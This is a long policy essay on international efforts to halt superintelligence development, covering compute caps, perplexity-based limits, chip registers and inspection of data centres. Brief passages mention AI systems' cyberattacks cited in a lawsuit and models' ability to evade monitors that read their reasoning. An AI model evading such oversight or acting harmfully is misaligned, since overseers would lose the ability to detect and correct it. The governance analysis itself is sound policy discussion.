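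However well the treaty is drafted, nobody can make the United States or China sign it, and their armed forces would still want the abilities it forbids. Some of the inspection technology is also not ready. Scher and colleagues think the owners of current chips could get around remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to stay off.

The threat of force is also much weaker against the two countries that would run the agreement. If China broke it, the American government would face the same decision as under MAIM: whether to attack a nuclear power's data centres. It would probably have better evidence and more international support than under MAIM, but the attack would be almost as dangerous.

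"Toothless" therefore describes the draft poorly for most countries, but more fairly for the two that matter most. The agreement could still restrain those two if both came to fear superintelligence more than they wanted it. They would then be in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, and would need proof of each other's restraint more than they needed a threat.

### Agreement and threat compared

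Although their supporters disagree, MAIM and the MIRI draft both work only if states can detect dangerous AI projects and stop them in time. Both might fail if developers could build superintelligence with a few ordinary computers.

| | MAIM | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Each state, for its rivals | The United States and China together |
| What crosses the line | A bid for dominance, most clearly fully autonomous AI research | Breaking limits on training, chips or research |
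| How states find out | Mainly espionage, with inspections if rivals agree | Inspections, chip tracking and espionage |
| Role of sabotage | The main restraint | A last resort |
| AI short of superintelligence | Several powers keep improving it | General-purpose AI stays close to its present level |

The main advantage of an agreement is that it gives states a reason to stop other than the fear of attack. A government that knows its rival has stopped has less to lose by stopping too. The draft also sets its limits well short of superintelligence, which leaves more time to respond to a violation. Members would promise in advance not to treat a measured strike under the agreement as aggression, whereas under MAIM the victim might see the same strike as the start of a war. However, a member whose data centres were under attack might not keep that promise.

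Unlike a treaty, threats don't require anyone else's consent. If they work, they also hold back AI less, because companies can go on improving it until they approach a red line. The two plans could be used in sequence. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that fear of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, which a treaty could then make permanent. If the treaty collapsed, its members would go back to threatening each other, though they would know much more about where the chips were.

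### Costs, cheating and the length of the halt

Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would mean giving up useful AI, hurting companies and financial markets, and ending the American lead. Whether a halt is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk and how much is lost with each year of waiting.

Suppose a future with a safe superintelligence is worth 100 units, extinction is worth nothing, and each year of delay costs *c* units. Without a halt, there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction, so the future is worth 90 units on average. A 20-year halt that lowers the chance to 5 per cent gives

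95 − 20c.

The halt is better if *c* is less than 0.25, meaning that each year of delay loses less than a quarter of one per cent of the value of the whole future. For someone who cares about all the generations to come, the loss is probably far smaller than that. It may be much larger for someone who thinks mainly of people alive now, some of whom would die before a safe superintelligence could cure them. The numbers are illustrative, but people who agree about the risk can still disagree about a halt because they weigh the loss from delay differently.

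Secret defection is a more serious problem for a halt than for most arms treaties, because a halt on superintelligence could fail completely if one country cheated. People generally regard the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a success because it kept the number of nuclear states low, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues rely on the size of today's AI projects to expose cheating, since these projects need thousands of scarce chips and many employees, any of whom might report a violation. They concede that leaders might eventually have to weigh the danger of a rival's hidden project against the danger of ending the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

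Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not wait until AI is clearly dangerous to halt its development, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous and a halt is much simpler before such a model exists. At present, inspectors would mainly have to stop people from training new models. If an existing model could do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor what people used it for, which would be far more intrusive.

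Existing AI models may already be able to speed up work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of speeding it up much. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If that estimate is even roughly right, a treaty that let companies use their current models freely would leave them with a powerful research tool, and the treaty would have to rely more on its restrictions on research.

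Some people also fear that a halt would never end. The draft has no expiry date, and either the United States or China could veto relaxing it. The Statement's conditions could be just as hard to meet, because it does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but it could also be too short, since nobody knows how hard the technical problem is. They would rather prepare for a halt lasting decades and let leaders end it early.

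Proposed conditions for lifting the halt include a safety field with years of proven success. If the halt kept safety researchers from studying more advanced models, the field might develop slowly, which could prolong the halt. The draft treaty does, however, allow exceptions to its training limits for safety evaluations.

Governments could also abuse the powers they would need to enforce a halt, such as tracking researchers and controlling large data centres. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but consider the alternative worse. Without a halt, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps leaving one to ten people in control of it, if anyone can control it at all. Their comparison is persuasive only if control is possible, which they doubt. If control is impossible, those few people would gain no lasting power, and the case for a halt depends on avoiding extinction.

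### Prospects in December 2026

Scher and colleagues describe one possible path to the full agreement, which they never expected governments to adopt all at once. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 repeats this path in shorter form. The United States and China would start by promising not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking its own chips. They would then set up secure communication channels, tell each other about their most powerful systems and give notice of large training runs. Next they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and finally they would bring other countries into a binding treaty. MIRI thinks a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could speed this up.

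The two governments have taken small steps in that direction. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

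The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the name is no evidence that the two sides are negotiating about AI far beyond human ability. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and the Chinese one refers only to "AI".

In public, Xi has sounded more willing than Trump to accept limits. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi spoke at the September summit of a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". Earlier that day, Trump had posted that AI should stay "exactly where it is", apparently meaning free of new restrictions. Officials from the two countries had nevertheless just held their first AI talks, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg,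 2026).

Xi's words are not a call for a halt. A government can promise human control and still build more advanced AI. Roytburg describes Beijing as courting other countries with its open-source models. China also has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so rules that slowed the United States might suit Beijing whether or not it feared superintelligence.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after Washington had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI and had discussed superintelligence without defining it. A Euronews headline from the day of the meeting, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), suggests that they remained far apart.

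The most specific result was an agreement, reported by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement also limits only how armies use AI, so a country could keep it while building a superintelligence.

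Andrea Miotti, who runs the nonprofit ControlAI, wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement to ban it. He made the case in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), published in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He says more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers support binding limits. He also concedes that the US government has little interest in international cooperation, and warns that within a few years building superintelligence might take so little hardware that nobody could monitor it.

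Some American groups have gone to court instead. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that the suit came just after Democrats, who had stressed the need to regulate AI, won back control of Congress. The complaint cites cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, as well as the companies' own warnings that their technology could someday destroy humanity. Even a complete victory would stop only five American companies. Chinese companies could continue, and Scher and colleagues estimate that they would catch up in about six months.

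## Limits on the computing power used for AI

A compute cap is the most impersonal of the strategies that trust no leader, because its enforcers only have to count the computation used to make a model and compare the total with a limit. They do not have to judge whether a company is careful or a government is peaceful. MIRI's draft agreement includes such a cap.

### Why the limits fall on computing power

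Developers need data, skilled researchers, good training methods and chips, and governments would find most of these hard to ration. As Aguirre points out, software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, but the chips used for AI are physical, expensive and extremely hard to make. A single company, ASML, builds the machines that etch them, TSMC manufactures the vast majority, and a few other companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design them. *Taking control* (2023) adds that these chips differ substantially from consumer hardware, so limiting them need not affect ordinary computer users.

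Under MAIM, a government has to guess what a rival's data centre is for. A cap makes the purpose irrelevant, because 10^25 FLOP is the same amount of computation whether a university, an army or an AI company uses it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) applies the same limit to civilian and military projects, so a state could not escape it by citing national security.

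An equal cap on computing power would still favour developers with better training methods, because they get a better model from the same amount of computing. Anthropic believes that it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. If that is true, the cap would favour Anthropic and do nothing about the trade secrets behind this advantage.

Computing power is also an indirect measure of danger. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A large model that only predicts the weather could exceed a cap while a smaller, more dangerous model stays under it.

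### Three proposed caps

Miotti's treaty, Aguirre's plan and the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues all set numerical limits, but the highest is a thousand times the lowest.

| | Miotti | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP in total, and 10^20 FLOP per second when running | 10^24 FLOP for new models, 10^23 for further training of existing ones |
| Lower tier | Regulation above 10^21 FLOP | Reporting above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP |
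| What counts | Computing needed to develop a system | All computing that goes into a model's output | All training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Exemptions | None for civilian or military projects | End users; the limits apply to those who build or host models | Specific applications, such as self-driving cars |
| Who may change the number | A new international agency, with yearly reviews by member states | Governments that host AI systems, "as appropriate" | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |

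Miotti's treaty forbids countries to build, possess or use systems above its limit. Taken literally, it would make people switch off many current models. Scher and colleagues let people keep using existing models but allow only a tenth as much computing for training them further as for training a new model. An existing model may already have been trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and a modest amount of extra training could make it considerably more capable.

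Aguirre's limit on speed addresses a different danger. He imagines a chief executive whose staff work a hundred times faster than the executive does. Even if every employee were loyal, the executive could no longer follow what the company was doing. The proposed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second is roughly the speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so it would still allow very large systems. Counting the computing used to run a model also covers "reasoning" models, which a cap on training alone would not fully cover because they improve their answers by computing for longer before they reply.

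Limits on computing power need rules for counting operations. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers often train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. Scher and colleagues would count operations both at face value and as 16-bit equivalents, then use the higher figure. A developer then couldn't halve its total by switching to 8-bit numbers. Officials would also have to decide how to treat a small model trained on a large model's answers, since it benefits from computing done outside its own training run. Aguirre wants a standards organisation, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to set these rules in a detailed technical standard.

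### The caps compared with the models of 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many considerably less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, yet Aguirre's cap would have allowed them at least ten times as much computing. When Aguirre proposed the cap in March 2025, he noted that it was higher than the total for any existing model and might need to change as people learned more.

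The disclosure alarmed some people who want an international agreement. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it really bad news for plans that depend on checking computing power. Another commenter inferred that secret projects would be easier than expected and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and Nesov assumes about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0 in his calculations. He guesses that a larger model, whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27. If so, Aguirre's cap would begin to restrict Anthropic in 2027. By then the company would already have models that speed up its research, which is the kind of progress a cap is meant to prevent. These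 are an outsider's guesses, because AI companies usually keep such figures secret.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have restricted developers much earlier. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The cap would have prohibited both of these 2025 models, which newer ones have since overtaken.

The low cap would restrict every leading developer, but it would be harder to police. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. If developers achieved half of that speed in practice, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, those chips would cost about $31 million, which many companies could afford, so inspectors would have to watch a great many smaller developers too. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take nearly eight months with 100,000 H100s,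 which would cost about $3 billion. Inspectors enforcing a cap that high would need to watch only a few very rich organisations, but it would have restricted hardly anyone in 2026.

For this reason, the MIRI draft requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At full speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so secretly violating the limit on unmonitored chips would be impractically slow, at least with today's methods.

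Choosing a threshold has already been a problem for American regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, and described the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, now thinks regulators can miss capable models if they rely on such a threshold alone. By his account, the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules for this reason. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP instead.

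That threshold would trigger regulation rather than a ban, so it would not stop Anthropic from building anything. McCandlish expects it to affect his company more than most, because efficient training keeps many of Anthropic's models below the current threshold. A company deserves some credit for recommending rules that would cover more of its own products, although regulation may also be easier for a large company to bear than for a new competitor.

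### How better algorithms erode a cap

Suppose training algorithms become *g* times more efficient every year. A fixed cap *C* then allows, after *t* years, a model equivalent to one that would have needed

C × g^t

at the start. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that efficiency was growing about sixfold a year. With *g* at 6, a cap of 10^24 FLOP reaches the equivalent of 10^26 when 6^t = 100, which takes

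t = ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years.

By then, developers who obeyed the cap could build models about as capable as those that take 10^26 FLOP to train today. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than that, so a cap that looks very strict at first would allow equally capable models in under three years.

Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold growth, and growth might be much slower under a halt. The table shows how much the assumption matters. Its last column gives the cap that governments would need after five years to keep models no more capable than those that can be trained with 10^24 FLOP today.

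| Yearly gain in efficiency (*g*) | Years until a 10^24 cap allows the equivalent of 10^26 | Cap needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4.1 × 10^21 |
| 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

Finke (2026) therefore concludes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a compute limit would not by itself pause AI development, even if it were set below the amount developers commonly use. It would still slow development. Suppose developers would otherwise triple their computing power each year while their algorithms became six times more efficient. Without a cap, their effective computing power would grow 18-fold a year, or 324-fold in two years. With a cap, it would still grow 36-fold over the same period.

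Governments could respond by lowering the cap. Miotti's treaty provides for this by having member states meet at least once a year to review the limit. But a falling cap affects more and more people. At sixfold growth, the cap would be so low after five years that a single H100 could exceed it in about a day and a half. Cheaper hardware makes this worse, and Aguirre acknowledges that officials may eventually have to monitor individual chips. He also accepts that computing power might stop being a useful measure, and values a cap largely as a way to gain time.

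The MIRI draft tries to reduce *g* itself by restricting research. It also requires any training run above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list. An inspector who found an unfamiliar method would have evidence of both forbidden research and a forbidden training run. This check would not cover smaller runs. If algorithms still improved sixfold a year, then after 2.6 years a run of 10^22 FLOP would match what takes 10^24 today, and 16 unmonitored H100s could finish it in about a week at full speed.

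Another way to slow research is to limit all the computing that companies spend on improving AI, including the many small experiments behind each large training run. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) tries to define which work should count. Westover and Sheffield would rather restrict some harmless work than overlook work that speeds up progress, and they ignore activities that use little computing. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but then companies could not use their remaining chips for safety research. Under a narrower definition, someone would have to classify the work, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe theirs as safety research.

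The effect of a halt on *g* is hard to predict. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives one reason to expect *g* to fall. Many new methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In the paper's made-up example, a technique makes training only 1.1 times more efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times more efficient at 10^25. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, nobody could get, or even confirm, the technique's full benefit. Past estimates of *g* come from years in which training runs were growing fast, so they may include gains that a cap would rule out. Developers would also have less reason to pay researchers to prepare for models they could not build.

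A cap alone might raise *g* instead. A company that cannot use more chips has more reason to look for better algorithms, and AI can help with the search. If AI doubled the speed of this research, each year would bring two years' progress and *g* would rise from 6 to 36. After about 1.3 years, the 10^24 cap would then allow the equivalent of 10^26. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow. Davidson thinks the dependence on scale is probably only a small obstacle to such an acceleration, based on his guess about how companies measure progress.

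A fall in *g* is therefore more plausible under a halt that restricts research and supervises chips than under a cap alone. In such a halt, the cap is easier to check, but success over a decade depends mainly on the research ban, which is much harder to enforce.

### Limiting capability instead

Computing power becomes a less accurate proxy for what AI can do over time, so governments or companies could try to limit AI's abilities directly. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want leading developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that its safeguards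 worked before it crossed each limit.

Altman and Brockman argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wanted what people want, if it were far beyond their understanding. Aguirre distrusts every builder for a similar reason, but he would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for now, while they want to approach it in stages. Notably, their argument comes from a company trying to build the technology. But their proposal relies on competing developers promising to restrain themselves, which is a weaker safeguard than a treaty with inspections.

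Such a limit needs a way of measuring ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for such things as solving problems and writing working code. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining. If a test text has *N* tokens, and the model gave the *i*th correct token a probability of p_i, then

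log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N).

Researchers also call this the pretraining loss. A lower figure is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, although he does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his plan for developers to promise not to cross a limit on this measure until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the programs that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

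Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit would account for better pretraining algorithms. A better algorithm lets a developer build a more capable model under the same compute cap, but it also lowers the model's perplexity, which would bring the developer closer to a perplexity limit. This advantage has become more important lately. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test text is fairly small.

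Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own curve, but thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most obvious is that it does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models, with their scores on an index of general capability.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
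|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 is far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's products improved enormously in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although pretraining hardly changed.

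Kaplan also objects that developers could change their scores by adjusting how they train or test a model. Another objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Lorica adds that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways of training. A perplexity limit would thus become less accurate in much the same way as a compute cap, as companies shifted their effort to whatever the limit does not count.

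Comparing companies is difficult too. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to any limit. If one company's model scores 0.90 on a text, an equally good model that splits the same text into 30 per cent more tokens would score 0.90 / 1.3, or about 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's danger zone. Measuring per character would correct this distortion, but OpenAI and Anthropic also test their models on different private collections of code. oaoage reports that only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

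Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would reflect the dangers people worry about more closely, but it would also replace one number with judgements about how to test each ability and weigh the results.

### Who sets and interprets the number

Finke describes a trade-off in choosing conditions for relaxing an agreement, because those that track the real risk most accurately are generally harder to verify. Choosing the limits themselves involves the same trade-off. FLOP are comparatively easy to count but are a poor measure of danger. Capability tests measure danger more directly, but people can disagree about the results, and whoever settles the disagreement gains power over every developer.

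A compute cap gives most of the power to whoever sets it. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, so they choose a low cap to be safe. In their draft, the United States and China could each veto a change to the cap, and companies in other countries would have to accept what those two governments decided. Aguirre's plan relies first on the governments that host AI systems. Without the international agreement he also wants, a government could raise its own cap whenever its companies came close to reaching it.

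Miotti's international agency would have even more discretion. It would adjust both thresholds and carry out its own research on controlling highly powerful AI. It could also lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. The agency would then be judging its own work, and it would gain permission to build superintelligence if it judged that work favourably.

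Under a perplexity limit, developers would have the most influence, at least at first. Each would test its own unreleased models on its own text and report the score. An outside body could instead test all the models on the same secret text, but it would need access to models that companies guard, and it would have to keep the text out of the companies' training data. Someone would also have to certify that a company had reached the milestone that allowed it to go further. Finke expects organisations with money at stake to work hard to satisfy such a condition, whatever its purpose, and warns that others might try to keep a restriction in place after it was no longer needed.

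Broader tests of capability would give outside evaluators more influence, but only as much as the companies allowed. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually good access to Anthropic and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason in a race, and publishing the details might well have made the race worse. But without the redacted evidence, rival companies and foreign governments cannot check the conclusions, and METR reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A limit based on such evidence would require China to trust an American evaluator's reading of documents that an American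 company had chosen to withhold.

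## Who inspects and who enforces

A limit on AI reassures a rival only if the rival can check that it is being followed. *Verification* gives the parties to an agreement ways to check this without relying on one another's word, so governments can make agreements with states they distrust. But the parties still have to trust whoever builds the instruments, interprets the results and acts on them.

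### What inspectors can find

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that many ideal tools were not yet technically possible, but that physical inspections of data centres could often replace them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined several possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*, making pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. They noted that states may refuse an agreement they cannot check.

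Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide inspection into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer's chips did what the developer declared, and they must find any undeclared work, whether on known chips or in a hidden data centre. The table covers the main methods, and its last column largely follows MIRI's draft agreement.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Who sees the information |
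|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Declared chips that disappear or move without notice | Chips that nobody declared | The treaty's technical body, the United States and China |
| Data centre inspection | Work that does not match the declaration | Work at hidden sites | Inspectors at the site, who pass on what is relevant |
| Checks built into chips | What each chip computed | Older chips, and chips whose owner has tampered with them | Whoever controls the checking software |
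| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects with many staff | Small, loyal teams | The body or government that receives the report |
| Intelligence gathering | Hidden sites, purchases and private conversations | Small or well-concealed projects | The agency that collects it, and anyone it chooses to tell |

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each government would have 120 days to find its large clusters and register the location, type, number and serial numbers of their chips. The government would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

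A register doesn't cover chips that a government leaves off it, but large sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that one H100 uses about as much electricity as a home. A data centre with 50,000 of them therefore draws as much power as a town. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track because, by Scher's estimate, about three factories make the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors could record everything that leaves those factories, although China is also developing its own supply chain.

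At a registered data centre, inspectors have to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Training normally requires chips to exchange far more data, so inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips to speeds that are fast enough to serve users but too slow for large-scale training. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work on computers they trust, and use power meters to check whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity.

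Developers would look for training methods that need less communication. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that governments might need about a year to install such restrictions, and that developers would need at least a year to work around them unless AI greatly sped up their research.

Chips that recorded their own activity would reveal the most. But an owner might tamper with them, and a manufacturer might build in a hidden flaw. Baker and colleagues warn that states may have to replace insecure chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop built-in checks that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state. Until then, an agreement would have to rely on in-person inspections.

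Whistleblower programmes could start almost immediately. The draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped employees from reporting violations, and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Secret projects that need more people are more likely to be exposed. If, for illustration, each participant had a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project with 1,000 people would have a 63 per cent chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 people would have a 2 per cent chance. A government could make exposure much less likely by threatening employees' families.

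American and Chinese officials would also interview AI researchers, but a researcher's own government could oversee the interview, which might make it dangerous to speak openly. Scher calls the ban on research, which is hard to check, one of the plan's weak points.

Intelligence agencies can monitor a rival without its permission, but they are reluctant to reveal how they learned something. Other countries may then have to take the US or Chinese government's word that a violation occurred, which is the kind of trust that verification is supposed to replace.

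Baker and colleagues recommend using several methods at once. If six independent checks each had an even chance of catching a violation, the chance of it escaping all six would be less than 2 per cent. But a government that controls the buildings, the guards and the technicians might defeat several checks together. Baker and colleagues also expect that, until engineers make substantial progress, states could get around the checks that rely on equipment.

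### Training on clusters too small to register

MIRI's draft proposal requires governments to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026), also from MIRI, describes a gap in this rule. A developer could secretly collect thousands of chips and divide them into groups below the limit, placed at separate sites and connected over the internet. Each group would process a different part of the training data and send the others its proposed changes to the model's weights.

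The draft already prohibited this, but the ban would have been hard to enforce. An inspector who found one group might have no evidence that it belonged to a network, and its owner could deny doing anything wrong.

The original registration limit counted only speed. Some older chips are much slower than an H100 but have just as much memory, so a group of them could stay within the limit and still hold a large part of a model. MIRI therefore proposes requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that the new limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training an advanced model and force the developer to use five times as many sites.

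A determined government could afford to pay double. The number of sites is a bigger obstacle, because a network would need tens of thousands of them, and any of the technicians who had to visit them might report the network. The estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to networks larger than anyone has tried, so they could be too high or too low. MIRI's later paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), treats distributed training as a problem for any rule that assumes advanced training needs a large, visible data centre.

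MIRI also expects American and Chinese inspectors to visit suspicious sites. But these two governments are the best able to build a secret network, and each could veto visits to its own sites, though a refusal would arouse suspicion.

### What inspection gives away

Even a government that obeys an agreement may have good reason to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an arms control deal needs monitoring that reveals enough to show a state is complying, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage, and that sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

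Their mathematical model includes a condition for a state to prefer compliance to secret arming. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, it is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an unsuccessful attempt. *S* is the largest reward the deal can offer the state for complying. *G* is how much better off the state is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of the programme. The left side is the expected loss from cheating. The deal ends if the programme succeeds, because everyone then notices, or if the other side detects it first.

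If λ is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, cheating is unattractive when the chance of detection is at least 44 per cent. If *G* rises to 200, because the prize is a superintelligence that would dominate every rival, the right side becomes 19. The left side cannot exceed 10, so even certain detection would not deter the state. But if λ fell to 0.01, a 9 per cent chance of detection would be enough.

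These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that making a secret project slow and unlikely to succeed can matter more than detecting it reliably. This supports the draft's plan to gather chips at a limited number of known sites. As under MAIM, fear of losing control would lower *G* and so reduce the temptation to cheat.

Monitoring also creates dangers for the state that accepts it. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because Saddam Hussein's government thought the United States would use them to help overthrow it. Iraq was not hiding a weapons programme, but its obstruction kept inspectors from ever fully reassuring other countries, which contributed to the war of 2003.

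Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France demanded them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of the period limited the construction of large warships, which each country could count through ordinary espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside, though the superpowers accepted inspections in the rare cases where they would reveal few secrets.

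AI inspections could reveal secrets, such as how a company trains its models or what an army uses its computers for. A chip register would also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues consider this an advantage, because governments could more easily disable chips at known sites, and the prospect of that would deter cheating. A government that fears attack might view the register much as Iraq viewed the inspectors.

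The draft offers some protection by barring inspectors from taking data or storage devices away from a training site, and by allowing military data centres to have fewer foreign visitors and more automated checks. But a government would be particularly likely to hide a forbidden project in a military data centre, so limiting foreign visitors there would restrict inspectors where they most need access.

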